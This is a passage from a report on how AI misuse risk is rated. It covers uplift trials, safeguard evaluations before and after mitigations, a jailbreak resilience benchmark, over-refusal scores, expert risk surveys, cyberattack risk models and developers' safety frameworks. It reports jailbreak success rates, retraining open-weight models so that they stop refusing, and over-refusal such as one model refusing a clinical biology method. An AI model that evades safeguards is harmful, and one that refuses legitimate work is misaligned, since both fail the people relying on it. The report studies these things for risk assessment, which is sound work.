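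One of Zhang and colleagues' eight tests suggests that uplift also depends on what else the user has. In a long virology exercise, everyone received the paper that described the central method. The AI group scored 53.4 per cent and the other group 58.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper. They also report problems with the exercise, including instructions that were missing a part, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

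People often did not make full use of what the models could do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone frequently outscored beginners who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined a photograph of a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have benefited more, although within the AI group, heavy users were not noticeably better at growing cells.

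The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans wrote it for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND, after re-examining the trial's chat transcripts. Many people had attributed the weak result to users' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. If bad advice was also a cause, better models could remove that cause without any change in the user.

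In Rodriguez and colleagues' chart, 2026 models give more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. Scores on written tests have also risen. The latest models score 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test when they take it alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The estimate of 1.42 may therefore be too low for current models. It is unclear by how much, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and beginners may not be able to follow the advice even when it is more accurate.

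Such trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR's post notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. The post proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict practical help, and using the quick tests for releases in between. This makes sense only when a developer can tighten safeguards later and the stakes in the meantime are tolerable. For a model with published weights, a trial that finishes after release is too late to change the release decision.

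The post also points out that the trial covers only beginners. AI might help a team of trained biologists in ways that such a trial cannot detect. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit expert teams and to define success for research that nobody has done before.

### Results before and after safeguards

The laboratory trial varied what the user had and kept the filters off, but the same model can also give very different results depending on its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results both without safeguards and with them. Results without safeguards approximate the harm someone could do after defeating all of them, while results with safeguards show what the product does for a user who faces them. Different combinations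 of the two results suggest different decisions.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind the developer's own servers, with restrictions | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

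A developer can use a capability rating to determine which row a model belongs in. Within the lower row, the choice between a restricted release and no release depends on the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They measured each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and then tested its safeguards with 39 open-ended requests that a separate safety filter had classified as unsafe.

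| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, had similar knowledge, so a capability scale would rate them about the same. Yet GPT-4o complied with at least three times as many dangerous requests. If the threshold for danger were 60 per cent accuracy, o1 might be suitable for release through OpenAI's servers with adequate security, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. If the threshold were 80 per cent, all four models would fall below it, and a report of capability alone would not show that GPT-4o's safeguards were weak.

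Bowen and colleagues chose both lines only for illustration. Their compliance rates are rough because one request out of 39 changes a rate by about 2.6 percentage points. They had no access to versions of the four models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions that the models almost never refused. The resulting accuracy is at best a lower bound on what an unrestricted model could do.

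Their experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models comes closer to changing one thing at a time. Because the weights are public, the researchers could train the models further to comply with requests. Refusals fell sharply, while accuracy on the chemistry questions stayed about the same. The models would have received the same capability rating before and after, although the retrained models would help far more people who asked for something dangerous.

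The same experiment bears on a finding by Zhang and colleagues that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the figure is weak evidence about how the safeguards would respond to someone openly planning an attack, because participants who met no refusal may have asked only questions that would not trigger one. Bowen and colleagues deliberately used test questions of that kind, which reveal relevant knowledge without looking dangerous.

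Bowen and colleagues argue that both results are worth reporting even when one alone makes a convincing argument for safety. If a model can't do anything dangerous, the refusal results still show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. Similarly, a developer with excellent safeguards still needs to know how bad a theft of the weights would be. Testing does require keeping a version that never refuses, which is itself dangerous. They think strict security and limited access can manage this danger, though the developer still takes on some risk to run the test.

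When Bowen and colleagues reviewed published reports in early 2025, few developers gave both results. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version still refused, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta published a single sentence on chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1 and did not say which version it had tested.

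Testing a system both with and without safeguards still doesn't give a probability of harm. Results with safeguards show how often particular requests succeed, but they go out of date when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Results without safeguards show how much harm could follow if that happens. Neither measures how many people will try to misuse the system or how persistent they will be. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also provides little information about systems that cause harm unprompted.

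### The same systems under attack

A safeguard that stops an ordinary harmful request may fail against a user who works to get around it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard AI tests, measured this difference on 39 publicly available systems. It gave each system one grade for its answers to ordinary harmful requests and another for its answers when testers used jailbreaks to get past its safeguards.

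According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than for ordinary requests. The grade fell by one level for 29 systems and by two levels for six. Of the six, five went from "Good" to "Poor" and one from "Very Good" to "Fair". The other four systems kept their grade. Three systems had a "Very Good" grade for ordinary requests, but no system did better than "Good" under attack.

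In its introduction to the benchmark, MLCommons makes the seemingly stronger claim that none of the 39 systems had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. The two statements are compatible because each grade covers a range of scores. Scores run from 0 per cent (best) to 100 per cent (worst), and "Good" covers roughly 8 to 23 per cent. A system could therefore worsen from 8 to 23 per cent and keep its grade, then drop to "Fair" at 24 per cent. Cox described the same range compression in risk matrices, but here it affects a grade for safeguards.

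MLCommons calls the decline in a system's performance under attack the Resilience Gap. It helps estimate likelihood because it compares the same system with and without an attack, so differences in capability between systems cannot explain it. A developer could give more weight to the ordinary score if it expects mainly curious or careless users, or to the score under attack if it expects determined attackers.

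But the gap alone is a poor summary. Suppose one system scores 2 per cent on ordinary requests and 12 per cent under attack, and another scores 40 and 45 per cent. The second has the smaller gap but is worse in both conditions. To compare the systems, a reader needs at least two of three numbers for each: the ordinary score, the score under attack and the gap.

The benchmark also can't measure how often real users will attempt a jailbreak, because MLCommons chose the mix of attacks. Someone with more time or a newer method might do better than its testers. The benchmark grades systems partly by comparison with a reference system, so "Good" does not correspond to any fixed probability of harm. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems in this early version, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose between products.

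### The cost of refusing

A developer could eliminate almost all harmful answers by having its model refuse every question about chemistry or biology, but the model would then be useless to a pharmacist or a biology student. A deployment decision has to account for this loss of usefulness, which neither a severity rating nor a capability rating includes.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both potentially harmful answers and over-refusal. The researchers wrote 1,010 prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model, covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each prompt had four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer, and a harmless counterpart to check whether the model would refuse a legitimate request. Every model received a score out of 100 on each measure, where lower is better.

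The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Their scores are now mainly useful as an example of how a merged rating behaves. Suppose a company wants one number and calculates

merged score = harm score + w × over-refusal score

where w is the importance it gives to over-refusal relative to harm. The last three columns show the result for three values of w.

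| Model | Harm | Over-refusal | w = 0.25 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 19.5 | 35.9 | 79.5 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 23.0 | 26.9 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.6 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best merged score when w is 0.25 and the worst when w is 3, although the model is the same. When w is 3, its score is also close to DeepSeek-R1's, at 79.5 and 78.2. Yet Claude had the lowest harm score of the four models and the highest over-refusal score, and DeepSeek-R1 had the reverse. A hospital choosing a research assistant and a company opening a chatbot to the public could reasonably prefer different models, but they could not see why from the merged scores.

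The right value of w depends on things the test doesn't measure, such as how much damage a harmful answer does and how many users ask legitimate questions. Suppose a product receives 100,000 legitimate biology questions for every dangerous one. Even a low rate of over-refusal would affect far more people than a high rate of harmful answers. That over-refusal could still be justified if a single harmful answer might contribute to a catastrophe. Whoever has to decide can see the tradeoff in the two scores, but the scores alone cannot settle it.

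The harm score rates answers to a fixed set of prompts. Knight and colleagues call it an average risk score, but it does not measure risk, because it does not account for how often anyone would send those prompts or what would happen next. It probably also mixes safeguards with capability, because a model that tried to help but lacked the knowledge could also get a low score. A careful comparison would therefore report a capability result alongside both scores.

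Over-refusal is still a problem in newer models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biologist asked several models to research a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and the biologist rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. The test used one question and one grader, so it can't establish a rate of over-refusal.

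The effect of a refusal depends on the alternatives available to the user. If a freely downloadable model gives an equally good answer, a refusal inconveniences the legitimate user and barely slows anyone else. Developers can reduce mistaken refusals with practice. METR's post recommends introducing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because customer complaints and stress tests help developers find the harmless questions that their filters block.

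## Can likelihood be estimated? Expert ratings and risk models

An experiment can measure how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many people will attempt an attack next year. Somebody has to estimate that, either by stating a probability directly or by building a model that divides the question into smaller ones. Both methods rely heavily on expert judgement, so it helps to know how closely experts agree when they rate the same thing.

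### How consistently people rate software flaws

CVSS is an easier test of agreement than forecasting, because raters only have to describe a flaw. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each rated four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. The study focused on three metrics that experienced analysts had described as contentious: Attack Vector (where an attacker can strike from), User Interaction (whether a victim must act) and Scope (whether the damage can reach beyond the flawed component).

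The last column gives Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would produce.

| Metric | Flaw | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Flaw in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| User Interaction | Malicious script that runs when a victim clicks a link | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
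| User Interaction | Malicious script stored on a website, which runs for every visitor | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five different flaws | Unchanged, about 60% each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The disagreements were understandable. A malicious PDF usually arrives over the internet, but it does its damage when a program on the user's own computer opens it. Some raters counted visiting a web page as an action by the victim, and others did not. FIRST's guidance covers these cases, but it is spread over three documents, which about 30 per cent of the participants had never read.

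One such choice can change a flaw's label. The easily exploited flaw from the earlier CVSS example scores 9.8, which is Critical. If the rater decides that a victim has to act, the score drops to 8.8, which is High, even though the flaw itself hasn't changed.

Participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them rated two of their original flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent gave at least one flaw a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter. Years of experience made no detectable difference, although people who consulted the official documents while rating did better. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "Physical" as the attack vector to get the low score that seemed right.

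These figures probably overstate the usual disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics known to cause trouble. FIRST has since removed one of them, Scope, from CVSS. The researchers did not focus on the impact metrics, because ratings of impact depend heavily on details that a short description leaves out. Their results give no reason to think that people agree more about impact.

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, did test impact. They gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws, and compared their ratings with those of FIRST's working group. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with several years of it, and 19 security professionals. None had rated flaws with version 3 before.

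Between 30 and 60 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the group and the metric. Both groups of students misjudged User Interaction 45 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for professionals. On the other metrics, professionals were no more accurate than students with security training. Untrained students made their largest errors on impact. Their average error for availability was 0.82 of a step, compared with 0.51 in each of the other groups. Confident raters made fewer mistakes about confidentiality and integrity, but not clearly fewer about how easy an attack would be.

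Most errors were only one step on the scale, however, and the overall scores were close to the working group's. Errors in different metrics can partly cancel, as can errors by different raters. This is a reason to average several people's ratings, though averaging does not help when most of them misread a metric in the same way.

The two studies weaken one argument for leaving likelihood out of a rating, that experts can at least agree about the rest. Capability evaluations have an advantage over CVSS here because testers observe what a model does rather than having to judge it from a paragraph of text. But experts still have to decide whether the result crosses a threshold and whether a poor result means the model lacks the ability.

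### The survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent attempt to get experts to estimate the likelihood of AI harms. It is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, covering 24 risks from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Participants rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each risk.

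For each risk, participants distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur within five years, instead of giving separate numbers for severity and probability. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The table shows two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
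| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Saeri and colleagues calculated two results from each distribution. The first is the likelihood of catastrophe, given by the points on level 5. The second is the average level, weighted by the points. They call this mean severity, but it is a combined rating because it depends on probability as well as harm.

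Averaging the levels hides large differences in risk, because each level covers losses about a hundred times larger than the one below. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, and another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3. The first expects a loss of at most $100 million and sees no chance of catastrophe. The second sees a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and expects a loss of at least $50 billion.

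The five risks with the highest mean severity show the same problem on a smaller scale. These figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies add no new AI safeguards.

| Risk | Mean severity | Likelihood of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
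| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The mean severities are almost identical, but the highest likelihood of catastrophe is about two-thirds greater than the lowest. The rankings also differ. Competitive races tie for first on mean severity but come fourth of the five on likelihood of catastrophe. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones are not among the top five, although the experts put the chance of catastrophe from them at about 17 per cent, well above the figure for false information. Someone who wanted to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore set different priorities from someone who went by mean severity.

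Most of the intervals overlap, so much of the order is uncertain. The intervals also show uncertainty about the average answer, and individual experts' answers vary more widely than that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record.

These probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists, some of them self-nominated, who rated risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The probabilities also look hard to believe when combined. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 per cent. The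 researchers warn against this calculation because catastrophes are probably correlated, but the combined chance would still be high even if the correlation were strong.

They describe their figures as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That may be close enough to show that a risk deserves attention, but not to make a release decision when the break-even probability lies within that range.

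The survey also asked about a future in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent. The experts therefore thought that the likelihood of catastrophe from the same kind of capability depended greatly on what people did about it. The researchers did not specify the efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The questions were also about AI in general, so a developer cannot use the answers to work out how much risk a particular model would add.

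### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

With a risk model, experts answer narrower questions and the model combines their answers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

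The team began by choosing nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets with malware that keeps changing its form. In one, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application, encrypt its files and threaten to publish them. The team left out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power station.

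For each scenario, the model calculates a yearly loss from four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps. It took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, which has 14 categories such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. As with the links from capability to harm, the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps. In an invented example, criminals have a 10 per cent chance of getting in, an 80 per cent chance of running their code, a 50 per cent chance of spreading through the network and a 50 per cent chance of encrypting the files:

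0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2 per cent

If an AI system raises the chance of getting in to 25 per cent, the overall chance rises to 5 per cent. If it instead only makes running the code certain, the overall chance rises to just 2.5 per cent. How much a capability matters therefore depends on how likely attackers were to fail at the step it helps with.

Next, the team estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. It relied on crime statistics, case studies and security company reports, mostly from before AI tools were common among attackers. One specialist reviewed each model.

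The team then linked these factors to two tests of cyber skill. Cybench has 40 contest exercises, which the team ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Anyone can then enter a new model's test results to get a new risk estimate without surveying the experts again.

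Nine security experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more scenarios, the team prompted language models to answer as experts with different backgrounds would, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each estimate. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show the possible yearly losses in dollars and how likely each level of loss is under the model.

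In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. The team had included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably, so this result is not very surprising. The finding that none of the four factors dominated is more informative. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage. It did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse.

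The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than for probabilities of success. The experts also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. The language models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their quantities were often lower and their estimates were less uncertain, especially for highly capable AI. Nobody has compared either set of estimates with later attacks, so the models' lower uncertainty doesn't show that they were more accurate.

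Several simplifications limit the results. The scenarios include phishing, but neither test covers social engineering (deceiving people), so the team had to assume that technical skill gives some indication of skill at deception. The models treat each step as a complete success or failure, and they assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by altering a downloadable model. The estimates therefore describe the risk from a capability without working safeguards, and a developer that hosts its own model would have to account for the effect of its filters and access rules.

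Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The best "current" system in their analysis had solved about 60 per cent of Cybench, and AI systems have since become far more capable at cyberattack. Their estimates for a system that can solve every task in both tests were significantly higher, and are probably more relevant now.

### The Shanghai laboratory's three-part analysis

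Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also looks beyond capability, but it does not calculate a loss. It considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For a cyberattack, these might be a system connected to the internet, a criminal group and the ability to write working attack code. It identifies red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

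The laboratory then assigns each model to a zone for each area of risk. Green allows routine release with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release. The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 and put none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none were for cyberattack. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

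The zones have an advantage over SaferAI's results because each zone leads to an action. But the analysis of environment and threat source serves mainly to choose the scenarios. A model's zone depends on its performance in tests, such as finding hidden text on a server or correcting a laboratory procedure, and on how often it refuses dangerous questions. The zones don't include an estimate of how many criminal groups exist or how often they will attempt an attack.

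Thirteen of the 18 tested models have public weights, and the other five are available only through their developers. A yellow rating calls for controlled release, which is no longer possible for the 13 open models.

### A small risk model

A simple model shows what an estimate of likelihood adds. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. An AI system then raises the success rate to 5 per cent, as in the four-step example, and may also attract more attempts.

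| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2% | $1 million | $2 million |
| AI raises the success rate | 100 | 5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| AI also doubles the attempts | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |

The harm from one successful attack is the same in every row, so a severity-only rating would not distinguish them.

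A capability test mainly helps estimate the success rate. Even then, someone has to judge how far the result carries over to real targets, and experiments such as the trial with laboratory novices can help. A test gives only a hint about the loss per success, for example if it shows that a system could help criminals break into larger companies. It provides almost no information about the number of attempts, which depends on how many criminals can use the system, what else they could use and how likely they think they are to be caught. SaferAI's experts also disagreed most about these kinds of quantities.

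Suppose a restriction would cost $4 million a year, including the benefits that legitimate users lose, and would return the risk to its level without AI. If AI affects only the success rate, the restriction prevents $3 million in expected losses and is not worth its cost. If attempts also double, it prevents $8 million and is worth it. A developer could therefore run the capability test perfectly and still make the wrong choice by misjudging how AI changes the number of attempts.

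The estimates will be uncertain. In the second row, the expected loss is $5 million, but each of the three inputs could be twice as high or half as high. If all three are too high, the true loss is about $0.6 million, and if all three are too low, it is $40 million. A simulation that treats the errors as independent gives a narrower range, because they are rarely all in the same direction. If half and double each input mark the ends of its 90 per cent range on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the loss is about $1.5 million to $17 million. But if all three inputs rest on the same optimistic assumption, their errors will be in the same direction, and the wider range is the appropriate one.

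Comparisons between rows can be more reliable than the totals. The second row is 2.5 times the first, whatever the number of attempts and the loss per success, provided that AI changes neither. An expert who cannot say whether an attack costs $1 million or $3 million may still be able to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success. SaferAI's comparisons with a world without AI are more reliable for the same reason, but only where AI doesn't change the other factors.

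### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Critics can fairly call such estimates guesses. Only nine people supplied the human estimates in SaferAI's study, and the Delphi study measured what its participants believed. EPSS has a great advantage over both because its developers can check each forecast against recorded attacks a month later. An estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened may never be checked this way, but researchers can test a model's predictions about common crimes, such as how many small companies criminals will extort in a year. If those predictions are wrong, the model's estimates for rare attacks deserve little trust.

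A developer that leaves the number out is still guessing at it. If it imposes the $4 million restriction because the harm is severe, it is acting as though the restriction will prevent at least four successful attacks a year, and if it releases the model without the restriction, it is acting as though the number is lower. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific estimates lets other experts find exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do with a label such as "High". For example, an outsider with records of attempted attacks could correct the figure of 100 attempts.

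This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them accurate. For the reasons given earlier, ranking by severity is still defensible when the evidence does not suggest that one harm is more likely than another.

A developer can often avoid relying on a precise estimate by calculating the point at which its decision would change. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, the $4 million restriction pays for itself when criminals would otherwise make more than 120 attempts a year. People who track criminal groups can then judge whether the AI system would add more than 20 attempts to the existing 100, which is easier than forecasting the total loss. The break-even point falls to 60 attempts at a success rate of 10 per cent and rises to 240 at 2.5 per cent, so a better test of whether attacks succeed could settle the decision even if the forecast of attempts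 stays rough.

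## How AI developers' capability levels treat likelihood

AI developers define their capability levels in published safety frameworks. Under most of these frameworks, developers consider likelihood, usually after rating a model, when they judge whether its safeguards are good enough. They seldom quantify the likelihood.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. An earlier version also had Low and Medium, which OpenAI dropped because they did not affect its decisions.

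OpenAI tracks a field this closely only if it meets five conditions: the capability has a plausible causal route to severe harm, evaluators can measure the capability, and the harm is severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these conditions requires the harm to be probable, since a causal route can exist even if hardly anyone would ever take it.

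The two levels differ mainly in how new the threat is. High covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical covers those that present a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

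Under these definitions, a model that made a familiar attack a hundred times more common could be rated High and one that made a new attack barely possible could be rated Critical, even though the first could easily have the larger expected loss.

Likelihood appears in OpenAI's reasons for some thresholds. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. The associated risk is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. OpenAI doesn't state the starting likelihood or the size of the increase. The starting likelihood matters because doubling a yearly probability of 1 in 10 adds ten percentage points, a hundred times as much as doubling a probability of 1 in 1,000.

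The same label also leads to different actions in different fields. A High rating in AI research requires only tighter security. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In cybersecurity, it needs both and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against the model acting on its own. A Critical rating in any field requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

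OpenAI assesses likelihood more directly in a second step, which it describes as evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur in the context of deployment". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, first receives a report on the model's capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, how well the safeguards work and how much risk would remain. It must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

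OpenAI does not define "sufficiently". Two members of the group could agree that a release carries a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of severe harm but disagree about whether to approve it, and nothing in the framework would settle which of them is right.

The capability level leaves out safeguards because of the order of the two steps. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The rating should therefore stay the same regardless of how well the model is protected. But OpenAI requires a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights.

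### OpenAI's second framework and the EU code

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In this document, OpenAI states that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. The company has no comparable method yet for harmful manipulation.

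The document's "risk tiers" again describe abilities, so they do not supply the missing estimate. Tier 3 for cyberattack has almost the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the harms it covers start at a much lower level: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI thus uses nearly the same description of a capability with two definitions of severe harm whose financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. A reader who knows only that a model is in the top tier cannot tell how large a harm the rating refers to or how probable that harm is.

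OpenAI considers the probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It records why it finds that risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. This record is more useful than the tier to anyone reviewing the decision later, because it shows which assumption to check.

The European Commission published the EU code in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score, and it may be qualitative. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer can therefore estimate likelihood as required and still end up with one rating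 that combines it with severity.

The code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. Developers can choose to add propensities or risk estimates to the definitions. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) wrote a template for companies' frameworks, based mainly on the code, that includes the estimate of probability in risk analysis and makes the decision about how much risk to accept a separate stage.

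### Google DeepMind's expected harm

Google DeepMind comes closer to including likelihood in the level itself. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version, the first level for cyberattack requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the first level for biological and other mass-casualty weapons has similar wording.

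If "expected harm" means expected loss, a model that made a terrible attack possible but left it extremely improbable might not reach the level. But the framework gives no figure for probability or severity, and DeepMind's evaluators still test what the model can do. They have to judge how much a skill would raise expected harm, so the level relies on an assumption about likelihood that outsiders cannot inspect. When a model reaches a level, DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

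### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in separating thresholds from risk. Earlier versions of its policy tied capability thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels, each with a set of required protections. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, mainly calls for arguments. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July lists each threshold alongside Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

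The first threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Although the threshold is defined by ability, the safeguards are judged by the change in likelihood, which is the right quantity for judging a release. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" here either.

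Another threshold depends partly on how people use a system. It covers AI that an organisation relies on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could be below this threshold in a small firm's help desk and above it inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained, and testing the model alone could not distinguish the two cases.

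Anthropic's most precise threshold is for AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. These figures make it easier to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but they cannot be converted into a probability of harm.

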